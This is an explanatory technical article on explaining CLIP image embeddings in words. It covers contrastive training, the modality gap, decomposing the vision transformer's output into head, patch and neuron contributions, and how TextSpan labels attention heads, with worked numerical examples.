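# Explaining CLIP embeddings in words: TextSpan, SpLiCE and the problem of abstract concepts

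## CLIP embeddings and what it means to explain one in words

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in 2021. The image encoder takes a picture, and the text encoder takes a sentence. Each returns a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, called an embedding. Both kinds of embedding lie in the same space, so a program can measure directly how well a picture and a sentence match. Char, Domingo-Enrich and Balestriero (2026), in *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance*, call CLIP a standard building block for image generation, video understanding and models that answer questions about pictures.

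A person can't interpret the numbers in an embedding directly. But the text encoder can place any word in the same space, so one way to read an image embedding is to find the words whose vectors account for it. Two methods use this idea. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) introduced TextSpan, which describes parts of the image encoder. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method for describing single embeddings. Both depend on how training aligns the text and image encoders.

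### Training and zero-shot classification

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. To cover many subjects, they searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries and kept up to 20,000 pairs per query. They first trained a model to write out each caption, but it learned slowly. Matching captions to images is much easier, and training on this task instead of on predicting a caption's words made learning about four times as efficient.

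Each training step takes a batch of N pairs (32,768 in CLIP's case), computes all the embeddings and scales each to length 1. It then computes the cosine similarity of every image with every caption. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles, and for vectors of length 1 it is simply the dot product. The loss for image *i* is

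$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\exp(x_i \cdot y_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(x_i \cdot y_j/\tau)}$$

where *x* stands for image embeddings, *y* for caption embeddings and τ for a learned number, the temperature. The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the correct caption. Training also computes the same loss in the other direction, from captions to images, and averages the two. A low temperature magnifies small differences in similarity, and CLIP's final value, 1/100, is very low.

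CLIP's contrastive loss trains the image embedding to distinguish the right caption from the others in the batch, which doesn't require a complete description of the image. Properties that captions seldom mention are therefore probably represented more weakly in the embedding than those they mention often.

The same calculation can be used to classify photographs. The user puts each class name into a template such as "A photo of a {label}.", embeds the resulting sentences, and assigns each image to the class with the most similar sentence. This method, called zero-shot classification, needs no further training. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes, the best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy, matching ResNet-50, an earlier network trained on 1.28 million labelled examples.

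To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose CLIP embeddings have three coordinates instead of several hundred, and a photograph of a dog has the embedding (0.6, 0.8, 0).

| Caption | Caption embedding | Cosine similarity | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A photo of a dog." | (0.30, 0.10, 0.95) | 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.26 | 87.9% |
| "A photo of a cat." | (0.40, 0, 0.92) | 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.24 | 11.9% |
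| "A photo of a car." | (0, 0.25, 0.97) | 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20 | 0.2% |

Dividing by the temperature turns the similarities into 26, 24 and 20. Taking the exponentials of those numbers and rescaling them to add up to 1 gives the last column. The similarities are low and close together, but one caption still gets a fairly high probability because only the differences between the scaled values matter. If these three captions made up a training batch, the loss for this image would be −log 0.879, or about 0.13.

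The wording of the text matters too. ImageNet contains both construction cranes and the birds, and the bare word "crane" has a single embedding for both. Radford and colleagues raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points with the template alone, and by another 3.5 by averaging the embeddings of 80 templates. A method that explains images with single words has the same ambiguity.

The embeddings also contain information that class names fail to pick out. Researchers test for it by training a linear probe, a simple classifier, on frozen embeddings. Radford and colleagues found that zero-shot accuracy was 10 to 25 points below the probe's on most datasets. Both methods classify an image by comparing its embedding with one direction per class, so the gap comes from the directions. The text encoder's direction for a class is often not the one that best separates that class in the images,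 so a description of an embedding in words may miss some of the information it contains.

### Inside the image encoder

Most work on text explanations concerns one type of image encoder, the vision transformer, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. It cuts the image into square patches and treats them as a sequence, much as a language model treats words. In a common size, ViT-B/16, an image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The encoder converts each patch into a vector and adds information about its position. It also adds an extra vector, the class token, which belongs to no patch and ends up holding the summary of the image.

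These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 12 of them in ViT-B/16. Each layer has two stages:

- In the attention stage, several attention heads work in parallel (12 per layer in this size). Each head gathers information from across the image, giving some patches more weight than others, and passes the result to the class token and to the other vectors.
- The second stage is an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that processes each vector separately.

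Each stage adds its output to the vector it receives, so the class token carries a running sum to which every layer contributes. After the last layer, the encoder multiplies only the class token by a matrix to produce the embedding in the shared space.

The running sum lets us describe the contribution of a single head. Mean-ablation is a standard test of whether a component matters. It replaces the component's output with its average over a dataset and measures how much accuracy falls. The average keeps whatever the component adds to every image, so the test removes only what varies from image to image.

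### Concepts as directions, and the modality gap

TextSpan and SpLiCE both assume the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that each concept corresponds to a direction in the shared space and that an embedding is roughly a sum of these directions, weighted by how strongly each concept is present. The embedding of a dog on a beach, for example, would be roughly a weighted "dog" vector plus a weighted "beach" vector. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings* (Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) gives a geometric reason to find this plausible. A space with many dimensions has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than dimensions, and these directions interfere little with one another as long as only a few are active at once.

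Bhalla and colleagues tested this assumption by pasting two images into opposite corners of a blank canvas, embedding the combination, and finding the weighted sum of the two images' separate embeddings that best matched it. For ImageNet pictures, the weights were 0.48 and 0.45, close to a plain average, and the weighted sum had a cosine similarity of 0.76 with the real embedding. For pairs of captions, the similarity was 0.88. So the assumption holds approximately, and better for text than for images. But the test covers only things that appear side by side, so it gives no evidence about relations, such as one object supporting another, where the same two objects could appear in either role.

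A second complication is the modality gap. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, found that CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the shared space. Across 5,000 images and their captions, the centres of the image and text embeddings were 0.82 apart. The maximum possible distance between two embeddings is 2. The made-up example has such a gap. All three captions have a large third coordinate and the photograph has none, so the captions are far more similar to one another (0.89 or more) than to the image. Classification still works because that coordinate adds nothing to any of the three scores.

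Liang and colleagues traced the gap to two causes. First, an untrained network already confines its outputs to a narrow cone, and two encoders with different random starting weights produce different cones. Second, training fails to bring those cones together. When they trained a model from scratch with a starting gap of only 0.04, the gap grew to 0.75, while in a model with an ordinary start it grew from 1.19 to 1.30. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists rival explanations, including insufficient training and flaws in the training data.

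Whatever its cause, the gap is a problem for text explanations. Any sum of the three captions with positive weights keeps a large third coordinate, so no such sum can point in the same direction as the photograph. SpLiCE avoids this by subtracting the average image embedding from the image and the average word embedding from the words before it compares them. Several attempts to narrow the gap after training have lowered performance. Dhimoïla and colleagues did better with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a set of directions and rewrites each embedding as a combination of a few of them. They removed the directions that were active only for images or only for text. In models including CLIP and its successor SigLIP 2, this nearly closed the gap without harming retrieval. They measured this on embeddings rebuilt by the autoencoder, which differ somewhat from the originals.

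Researchers disagree about how much CLIP's image and text embeddings share. In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders and found that almost all the resulting directions were active only for images or only for text. But many of those directions were nearly perpendicular to the ones that separate images from text. An image direction and a text direction could therefore still have related meanings, which is the least that an explanation in words requires.

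### Describing a component and describing an embedding

TextSpan and SpLiCE explain different things, and readers easily confuse the two. TextSpan takes an attention head, collects its contributions to the embeddings of many images, and picks from a fixed pool the sentences that best account for how those contributions vary. For one head the top choices included "A semicircular arch" and "An isosceles triangle", and Gandelsman and colleagues labelled it "shapes". The label describes the head's behaviour over a whole dataset, not what the head contributed to a particular photograph. If a head adds the same vector to every image's embedding, TextSpan has no variation to describe.

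SpLiCE represents one embedding as a short list of words and two-word phrases with positive weights. The list describes a single image and doesn't identify which part of the encoder each concept came from.

Evaluating either method often involves rebuilding the embedding from the explanation alone. The rebuilt embedding is called a reconstruction, and faithfulness is how closely predictions made from it match those made from the original embedding.

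### The encoders now in use, and an open question

Developers now prefer different models from the ones in these first experiments. Gandelsman and colleagues worked on three sizes of OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP, and Bhalla and colleagues mainly on a small OpenCLIP model. In 2026 the most prominent CLIP-style encoders are Google's SigLIP 2 and Meta's MetaCLIP family. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) paired 70 image encoders with three small language models and ranked the 210 combinations. SigLIP 2 and MetaCLIP models took most of the top places, and the best combination with OpenAI's original CLIP came 25th.

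According to *On the Limits of Scale* (2026), the open models Qwen3-VL and Molmo 2 contain SigLIP 2 encoders, and Gemma 3 contains the earlier SigLIP. Gemma 3 keeps its encoder frozen, so descriptions made with SigLIP's text encoder should still apply. Qwen3-VL's developers trained its encoder further along with the language model, so descriptions made with the original text encoder would need to be checked again. Some models have no separate encoder. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) notes that Gemma 4 12B feeds image patches directly into the language model, although the larger Gemma 4 26B still has an encoder.

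*A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Lin, Basu et al., February 2025) reviews text explanations of embeddings, including TextSpan and SpLiCE, and identifies two gaps. The methods had rarely been tried on models other than CLIP, particularly models that generate images or video. The work had also dealt mainly with simple concepts such as colour and location, so it was unclear whether the methods could explain abstract ones such as physical laws. TextSpan had gone somewhat further by finding an attention head whose descriptions were about counting, but the number of people in a photograph is visible, unlike a conservation law. An embedding may contain nothing that corresponds to such a law, or it may contain something that a list of short phrases cannot express.

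## Splitting an image embedding into the contributions of its parts

CLIP's image encoder adds up the outputs of its parts, so its final embedding can be split into the vector each part contributed. Gandelsman and colleagues worked out this split for layers, attention heads and image patches. The split needs no extra training and can be computed from one pass of the image through the encoder.

### From layers to heads and patches

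At layer *l*, the attention stage adds a vector *A* to the class token, and the MLP adds a vector *B*. If *z*₀ stands for the class token, then

$$z_0^{\,l} = z_0^{\,l-1} + A^l + B^l$$

After all *L* layers, the class token equals its starting value plus everything that the layers added. The encoder multiplies this total by the projection matrix *P*. Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term and then adding, so the embedding *e* is

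$$e = P z_0^{\,0} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} P A^l + \sum_{l=1}^{L} P B^l$$

The first term is the same for every image, because the class token starts from a learned value. Every other term is the direct contribution of one attention stage or one MLP. Each is a vector in the shared space, so we can compare it with the embedding of any sentence.

The attention terms split further. In standard code, a layer joins the outputs of its heads end to end and multiplies the result by one output matrix. As *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) shows, cutting that matrix into one block per head turns the layer's output into a plain sum over heads. Each head's output is itself a weighted sum over the vectors from which the head gathers information:

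$$A^l = \sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=0}^{N} a_i^{l,h}\,W^{l,h} z_i^{\,l-1}$$

Here *i* = 0 is the class token, and the values from 1 to *N* are the patches. The attention weight *a* is the share that head *h* gives to vector *i*, and the shares of one head add up to 1. The matrix *W* is part of the trained model and determines what the head passes on from each vector. Multiplying by *P* gives the contribution of one patch through one head in one layer:

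$$c_{i,l,h} = a_i^{l,h}\,P\,W^{l,h} z_i^{\,l-1}$$

A ViT-B/16 has 197 vectors, 12 layers and 12 heads per layer, so each image has 28,368 of these contributions. Summing them over patches gives one vector per head, and summing over heads and layers gives one per patch.

To illustrate, suppose the made-up photograph of a dog, with embedding (0.6, 0.8, 0), has two patches, one showing the dog and one showing grass. Suppose also that the encoder has two heads and that all the other terms are zero.

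| Contribution | Vector | Adds to "A photo of a dog." | Adds to "A photo of a cat." |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A, dog patch | (0.4, 0.1, 0) | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Head A, grass patch | (0, 0.1, 0) | 0.01 | 0 |
| Head B, dog patch | (0.1, 0.2, 0) | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Head B, grass patch | (0.1, 0.4, 0) | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Sum | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.26 | 0.24 |

The dog patch contributes 0.18 of the 0.26 score for "dog", but it contributes 0.20 to the score for "cat". The dog caption still scores higher because the grass adds 0.08 to its score and only 0.04 to the cat caption's. The contributions to one caption therefore show what raises its score, but explaining why it scores higher than another caption requires the difference between their contributions. Gandelsman and colleagues draw maps of both the contributions to a single caption and the differences between two captions.

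### Layer normalisation

The derivation so far skips one operation. Before the projection, the encoder applies layer normalisation to the class token. It subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. The division spoils the simple sum, because the standard deviation depends on all the contributions at once. Gandelsman and colleagues rewrite the operation as

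$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} \odot x \;-\; \left(\frac{\mu\,\gamma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} - \beta\right)$$

where *x* is the class token after the last layer, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of its coordinates, γ and β are the learned scale and shift, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The symbol ⊙ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate.

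They run the image through the encoder, record μ and σ, and treat both as constants for that image. Layer normalisation then amounts to a multiplication and the subtraction of a fixed vector. They merge the multiplication into *P* and divide the subtracted vector equally among all the patch-and-head contributions. The equal division is a convention. It adds the same amount to every patch, so it can't change which patch stands out.

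Each layer also normalises its own inputs. This doesn't change the sum over layers, which uses only their outputs, but the formula for a head uses the normalised version of each vector *z*.

Freezing the scale gives the right sum for the image as it stands, but it can mislead about what would happen without a given component. Removing a component usually shrinks the standard deviation, and dividing by a smaller number amplifies everything that remains, as *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) explains. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, estimated that this rescaling may account for about 30% of the compensation that follows the removal of an attention head in a language model. It should matter less at the end of CLIP's image encoder, because zero-shot classification depends only on the direction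 of the embedding. Scaling the whole embedding doesn't change its direction, so a change in σ has an effect only because the shift β stays fixed.

### Which layers contribute directly

Gandelsman and colleagues mean-ablated selected terms of the sum in three OpenCLIP models and measured zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet to find which terms carry the information. In the table, "class-token terms" are the heads' contributions from the class token itself (*i* = 0).

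| Model | Original accuracy | MLP terms averaged | Class-token terms averaged | Both averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 70.22% | 67.04% | 69.37% | 67.32% |
| ViT-L-14 | 75.25% | 74.12% | 74.38% | 73.87% |
| ViT-H-14 | 77.95% | 76.30% | 76.89% | 76.29% |

Averaging both groups reduced accuracy by less than 3 points in every model. Most of the information that separates ImageNet classes therefore enters the embedding from the image patches, through attention heads.

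They then averaged the attention layers' contributions cumulatively, starting from the first layer. Accuracy barely changed until they reached the last four layers, where it dropped sharply. In ViT-L-14, the last four of the 24 layers contain 64 heads, few enough for a person to inspect one by one. TextSpan labels these heads.

ImageNet accuracy measures only how well the embedding separates 1,000 object classes. An early layer could add information about lighting or image quality directly to the embedding and still seem unnecessary in this test. Checking whether early layers matter for such a property would require repeating the ablation on a task that depends on it.

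### Heatmaps from patches

The dot product of a patch's summed vector with a sentence's embedding is the amount that the patch adds to that sentence's score. Arranging these amounts by patch position gives a heatmap, and a user can make one for any text without running the image through the encoder again. Gandelsman and colleagues also subtract the average heatmap over all ImageNet class descriptions, which removes whatever a patch adds to every caption's score.

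They tested the maps on 4,276 ImageNet images with annotated object outlines. For each image, they made a heatmap for the correct class and applied a threshold to separate object from background. They scored the results by mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the overlap between the predicted and annotated regions divided by their combined area, averaged over regions. The heatmaps scored 54.50, compared with 47.47 for the best earlier method in the comparison, published by Chefer, Gur and Wolf in 2021. CLIP was trained only on whole images and captions, without object outlines.

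That lead depended on the set-up, and newer methods score higher. *ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025) reports the same 54.50 for the patch heatmaps but 61.95 for the method of Chefer, Gur and Wolf. In the same table, attention maps from DINO, an image model trained without captions, reach 69.44. The ConceptAttention method, which takes its maps from an image generator, scores 71.04 in *RefAM* (2025). Other methods are therefore better for cutting out objects, but the patch heatmap remains useful for explaining CLIP because its values are terms in CLIP's own score.

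A high value at a patch doesn't guarantee that the patch shows the thing in the text, because by the last four layers the vector at each position has absorbed information from the rest of the image. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) studied an extreme case, in which some patches in uniform background areas develop unusually large vectors that lose their local content and hold information about the whole image. In DINOv2, a successor to DINO, a linear probe on one of these outlier vectors classified ImageNet pictures with 84.5% accuracy, compared with 73.3% for a vector from the centre of the image. In OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, the outliers appear after the MLP of layer 6, and fewer than ten neurons there seem to drive them. Moving the outliers into an extra vector that doesn't correspond to any patch raised the segmentation score of OpenCLIP's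 last-layer attention maps from 34.7 to 40.0 mIoU.

The score that a heatmap divides up may also be high for the wrong reason. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2025) compared images of the same class with and without a particular part, such as a bird's tail. On a dataset of birds, the average CLIP score for the part was 15.58 when it was visible and 15.61 when it was not. This may be partly because the images without the part included more close-ups, which tend to raise the score. But the result also fits a simpler explanation, that CLIP scores a bird's tail partly by recognising the bird.

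Kazmierczak and colleagues tried to separate the object from its context by smoothing the heatmaps and giving more weight to heads whose maps overlap with annotated objects. This raised segmentation on ImageNet from 57.14 to 60.22 mIoU. The score for detecting whether a part was present also rose on ImageNet, from 0.495 to 0.596, but this is still too low for reliable detection, since 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

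### What the sum leaves out

A component can affect the embedding directly, by adding a vector to the class token, or indirectly, by changing the input to later layers. The sum counts the indirect effect as part of the later layers' contributions. So the small effect of averaging the MLP terms doesn't mean that CLIP would work without its MLPs, because the late heads still gathered patch vectors that the MLPs had helped to build.

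Researchers can measure a component's whole influence by changing its output, rerunning the later layers and seeing how the result changes. But this test can make an important component look unimportant, because networks often compensate for the change, which researchers call self-repair. Rushing and Nanda replaced the outputs of individual attention heads in language models with outputs from unrelated text, and found that later components often made up for part of the loss. The amount of compensation varied greatly between inputs and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect.

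### Following a neuron through later attention heads

In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) measured only one of the indirect routes by which an MLP neuron affects the embedding, the route through the later attention heads.

An MLP multiplies each vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. A neuron is one coordinate of the vector that the second matrix multiplies. At position *i*, neuron *n* in layer *l* has a number *p*, its activation, and adds *p* times a vector *w* to the vector at that position. The vector *w* is learned in training and is the same for every image.

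This addition stays in the running sum, so every later head can gather it. Putting *p* times *w* in place of *z* in the formula for a head, and adding up over all later layers, heads and positions, gives the neuron's second-order effect on the embedding of image *I*:

$$\phi(I) = \sum_{m>l}\;\sum_{h,\,i}\,\bigl(p_i\,a_i^{m,h}\bigr)\,\bigl(P\,W^{m,h}\,w\bigr)$$

Here *m* runs over the layers after the neuron's own layer *l*. The first bracket is the neuron's activation at a position times the attention that a later head gives to that position, a number that depends on the image. The second is a vector in the shared space that depends only on the model. The full version freezes the layer-normalisation scales, as before. A neuron followed by one particular head therefore always moves the embedding along the same line, and the image determines how far. But different heads have different lines,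 so the formula does not require a neuron's total effect to have a single direction.

The experiments used OpenAI's ViT-B-32, which has 12 layers. Replacing the second-order effects of all the neurons in a layer with their averages reduced ImageNet accuracy most in layers 8 to 10, around the layers whose heads contribute most directly. For layer 9, accuracy fell to 29.6%. Replacing the neurons' activations with their averages instead, and rerunning the rest of the network, left accuracy at 52.3%, and the paper attributes the difference to self-repair. In the larger ViT-L-14, accuracy fell less and the drop was spread across more layers.

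Gandelsman and colleagues report two regularities that make neurons easier to describe:

- Each neuron matters for few images. Averaging a neuron's effect everywhere except on the images where it was largest hardly changed accuracy, while averaging it only on the 100 images with the largest effects caused a significant drop. They conclude that the effect is significant for less than 2% of images.
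- Each neuron's effect is close to rank one, which means that a single direction, multiplied by a number that depends on the image, can stand in for it once the average effect is added back. Replacing every neuron's effect in a layer with this approximation cost almost no accuracy.

In layer 9, the single direction explained 48.2% of the variance in the second-order effects, far more than the 11.0% for indirect effects. About half of the variation still lay in other directions, which evidently matter little for ImageNet classification but may matter for other tasks.

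"Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP" describes a neuron in words by writing its direction as a weighted sum of a limited number of text embeddings, where weights can be negative. An algorithm called orthogonal matching pursuit picks the text that best matches the direction, computes the weights, subtracts the weighted sum from the direction, and picks the next text to match the remainder. The candidate texts were either the 10,000 or 30,000 most common English words, or about 28,000 image descriptions that ChatGPT wrote for the ImageNet classes. With 128 texts per neuron, the reconstruction came close to the original accuracy. Image descriptions worked better than single words when few texts were used, but the difference disappeared as the number of texts grew.

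Readers of an explanation see only the first few of those 128 texts. For one neuron, the top words included "snowy" and "frost". For another, they were "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet", and the images with the largest effects showed both cars and boats. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated concepts. A single label for this neuron would be wrong for some of the images that activate it.

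The researchers used these overlaps to check the descriptions. For a pair of classes, they collected words linked to the wrong class through the relevant neurons, then had a language model write scenes from those words and an image generator draw them. On average, CLIP classified 22.7 of 100 such dog pictures as "deer" rather than "dog", compared with 0.3 when the words came from random neurons. For four other pairs the rate was 5.3 to 8.0 per 100, still above every baseline. The word lists therefore capture something that CLIP uses, but they predict its mistakes only some of the time.

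A neuron's output can also change the attention weights of later heads and the activations of later neurons. The second-order effect leaves out both influences, because its formula takes the attention weights as given and skips the later MLPs.

### Choosing heads, patches or neurons

Attention heads are useful for studying the model as a whole, such as which kinds of visual property it uses. There are few of them, they contribute directly to the embedding, and a user can remove one head's contribution to see whether a property matters. However, *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (Bu and Gandelsman, 2025) points out that CLIP learns far more concepts than it has heads, so each head has to encode several. Even a head with a clear theme won't isolate one object or one word.

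Splitting the embedding by patch is the right choice for questions about a single image, such as which region raised its score for a text. The difference between the heatmaps for two texts shows which regions made the image match one text better than the other. Heatmaps are a poor guide to properties that have no particular location, such as the size of an object or the style of a photograph. If the highlighted patches lie in an empty background, the cause is more likely to be the outliers that Jiang and colleagues describe than anything in those pixels.

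Analyzing neurons is worth the extra effort when heads are too coarse, especially when the aim is to find unrelated concepts that the model has tied together. It also makes it possible to describe the MLPs, which direct contributions almost entirely miss. For segmentation, averaging the activation maps of the 200 neurons that best matched a class gave 59.0 mIoU, only slightly better than the 58.1 for patch heatmaps in the same test. The layer-by-layer ablations were slow, taking five days on one A100 GPU for ViT-L-14.

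If a neuron's effect has several directions, it can be split into finer units, each pairing the neuron with one later head. Bu and Gandelsman needed these pairs for the version of CLIP with a ResNet image encoder, where reducing each neuron to one direction lowered ImageNet accuracy from 70.7% to 66.9%, but reducing each pair to one direction did not lower it. Some of the pairs were still polysemantic. Before using single neurons in a new model, a practitioner should therefore replace each one with its main direction and check how much accuracy is lost on the task at hand.

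## Labelling attention heads with TextSpan

TextSpan chooses the sentences that best account for how an attention head's contributions vary. A person or a language model then reads the sentences and names the head. Gandelsman and colleagues applied it to the 64 heads in the last four layers of OpenCLIP's ViT-L-14.

### The algorithm

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the standard way to find the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, but it returns directions without names. TextSpan restricts the search to directions that belong to sentences in a fixed description pool. It tries to maximise the variance that a chosen set of sentences *T* explains:

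$$V(T) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl\lVert \mathrm{Proj}_T\,(c_k - \bar{c})\bigr\rVert^2$$

Here *c*ₖ is the head's contribution for image *k*, and *c̄* is its average over all *K* images. Proj replaces a vector with the nearest weighted sum of the chosen text embeddings. If a set of text embeddings explains all the variance, weighted sums of them can reproduce every difference between the head's outputs.

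Trying every possible set would take far too long, so TextSpan chooses one sentence at a time:

1. Run the images through the encoder and record the head's contribution for each.
2. Embed every sentence in the pool and project it onto the span of the head's outputs, which is the set of all their weighted sums. This removes the part of a text embedding that the head never produces.
3. Take the dot product of each sentence with every output, and compute the variance of these numbers over the images.
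4. Choose the sentence with the highest variance.
5. Subtract from every output its component along the chosen direction, and do the same to every text embedding.
6. Return to step 3 until the list is long enough.

Suppose a head's outputs for four images are (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the pool has three sentences. The outputs average to zero, so the variance of a sentence's dot products with them is the mean of the squared products. The vector for "sunset" is (0.8, 0.6), so its dot products are 1.6, −1.6, 0.6 and −0.6, and their variance is (2.56 + 2.56 + 0.36 + 0.36) / 4 = 1.46.

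| Sentence | Direction | Variance, round 1 | What is left after round 1 | Variance, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "red image" | (1, 0) | 2 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| "sunset" | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.46 | (0, 0.6) | 0.18 |
| "triangle" | (0, 1) | 0.5 | (0, 1) | 0.5 |

TextSpan chooses "red image" first and removes the first coordinate from everything. "Sunset" now points the same way as "triangle" but is shorter, because the subtraction removed most of it, so TextSpan chooses "triangle" second. Together, the two sentences explain 2 + 0.5 = 2.5, all the variance in the outputs.

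If we remove "red image" from the pool, "sunset" comes first and explains 1.46 of the variance. After the subtraction, the remaining outputs all lie on one line, and so does the remainder of "triangle". Together, "sunset" and "triangle" therefore also explain the full 2.5. The head and the explained variance haven't changed, but a person reading the new list would conclude that the head detects sunsets. In two dimensions, any two sentences whose embeddings don't lie on the same line would do equally well. Explained variance measures how well a list covers a head's outputs, so a list can score perfectly and still name the head wrongly.

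The list also omits the sign of the head's output along each sentence's direction. The outputs (2, 0) and (−2, 0) count equally towards the variance, so "red image" could come first for a head that mostly pushes embeddings away from red. A user can recover the sign for a particular image by checking whether the head's output has a positive or negative component along that direction. Gandelsman and colleagues drew heatmaps for the sentences with the most positive and most negative components. For one head that responds to places, the most positive sentence for a photograph was "Photo taken in Paris, France", and the patches that contributed to it showed the Eiffel Tower.

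Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2024) proved in *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition* that TextSpan is close to Simultaneous Orthogonal Matching Pursuit, an older signal-processing algorithm. That algorithm extends the method used for labelling single neurons to handle many vectors at once. It leaves the text embeddings unchanged, refits all the weights after each choice, and ranks candidates by the sum of their absolute dot products, whereas TextSpan uses the variance of the dot products. With the same ranking rule, the two algorithms choose the same sentences in the same order. This is because the remaining outputs are perpendicular to the sentences already chosen, so whatever a candidate shares with those sentences adds nothing to its dot products. In the example, "sunset" scores 0.18 in the second round with either its original direction or the shortened one.

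### The description pool and the accuracy test

To build a pool, Gandelsman and colleagues asked ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) for short, general descriptions, each naming one characteristic that many images could have. After looking at the first results, they asked for more sentences of the kinds that had appeared, such as descriptions of colours and letters, which brought the pool to 3,498 sentences. The additions make the labels for colour and letter heads more precise, but they also build the researchers' first impressions into the pool. If a head responds to something nobody thought of, TextSpan will label it with the nearest available sentences, just as the head in the example got "sunset".

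They then tested whether the sentences captured what the heads contribute. They replaced the contribution of each head in the last four layers with its projection onto the head's chosen sentences, and every other term of the embedding with its average. With 60 sentences per head, zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was 72.77%, compared with 75.25% for the intact model. Averaging the MLP terms alone lowers accuracy by about one percentage point, so the sentences don't account for the whole loss.

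They repeated the test with three other pools, using between 10 and 60 entries per head.

| Pool | Size | Origin | Accuracy compared with the general sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common words | 3,498 | Most frequent English words in a web corpus | Lower at every list length |
| Random vectors | 3,498 | Normal distribution, no text | Lower at every list length |
| Class-specific sentences | 28,767 | ChatGPT, 40 characteristics for each ImageNet class, without its name | Higher for short lists, similar at 60 |

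The class-specific pool had an advantage because ChatGPT wrote its sentences for the classes in the test. Still, the comparison shows that a larger and better-targeted pool mainly helps short lists.

The result at 60 sentences is weaker evidence for the labels than it seems. *From Weights to Concepts* reports that the matrix through which each head of this model writes its output has rank 64, so the head's 768-number output varies in only about 64 directions. Sixty sentences can cover nearly all of these, whatever the sentences mean. Shorter lists are a harder test, and people who name heads usually read only the first five sentences.

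Those five sentences leave out much of a head's variance. Basile and colleagues measured how much of that variance the first principal component explains in five families of image encoders, including CLIP and OpenCLIP. It explained about 50% in early layers and about 10% in late ones. No single direction can explain more than the first principal component, so the top TextSpan sentence for a typical late head accounts for at most about a tenth of the variance.

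### Heads with a clear role and heads without one

Numbering starts at 0, so the last four layers of ViT-L-14 are layers 20 to 23. The table shows some of the top five sentences for each of seven heads, with the names Gandelsman and colleagues gave the first five heads.

| Layer and head | Among the top five sentences | Name |
|---|---|---|
| 22, head 1 | "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle", "A sphere" | Shapes |
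| 22, head 8 | "A photo with the letter V", and the same for F, D, T and X | Letters |
| 21, head 11 | "Picture taken in Alberta, Canada", "Picture taken in Cyprus" | Geo-locations |
| 22, head 11 | "A charcoal gray color", "Minimalist white backdrop", "Image with a red color" | Colours |
| 23, head 10 | "Image with six subjects", "An image of the number 3", "The number fifteen" | Counting |
| 21, head 4 | "An image with dogs", "Dramatic skies", "A photo with the letter R" | None |
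| 21, head 3 | "Precise timekeeping mechanism", "An image of Andorra", "thrilling sports challenge" | None |

For several heads, Gandelsman and colleagues searched for the images whose head output best matched the head's top sentence, and the images fitted the text. They also used a head's output to measure similarity between images. For one photograph, a colour head retrieved black-and-white objects, while a counting head retrieved pictures of two objects. These checks are more convincing than the sentence lists alone, because the retrieved images could have failed to match. But the published examples are few, and the researchers judged them by eye.

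Naming a head takes judgement even when its sentences share a clear theme. Four of the five sentences for head 11 of layer 22 concern grey, sepia, white or black-and-white pictures. Gandelsman and colleagues called it a colour head, while Basile and colleagues described it as specialised in shades of grey. Head 10 in the same layer has sentences about yellow, orange, green and pink, so the name "colours" would suit both heads but hide the difference between them.

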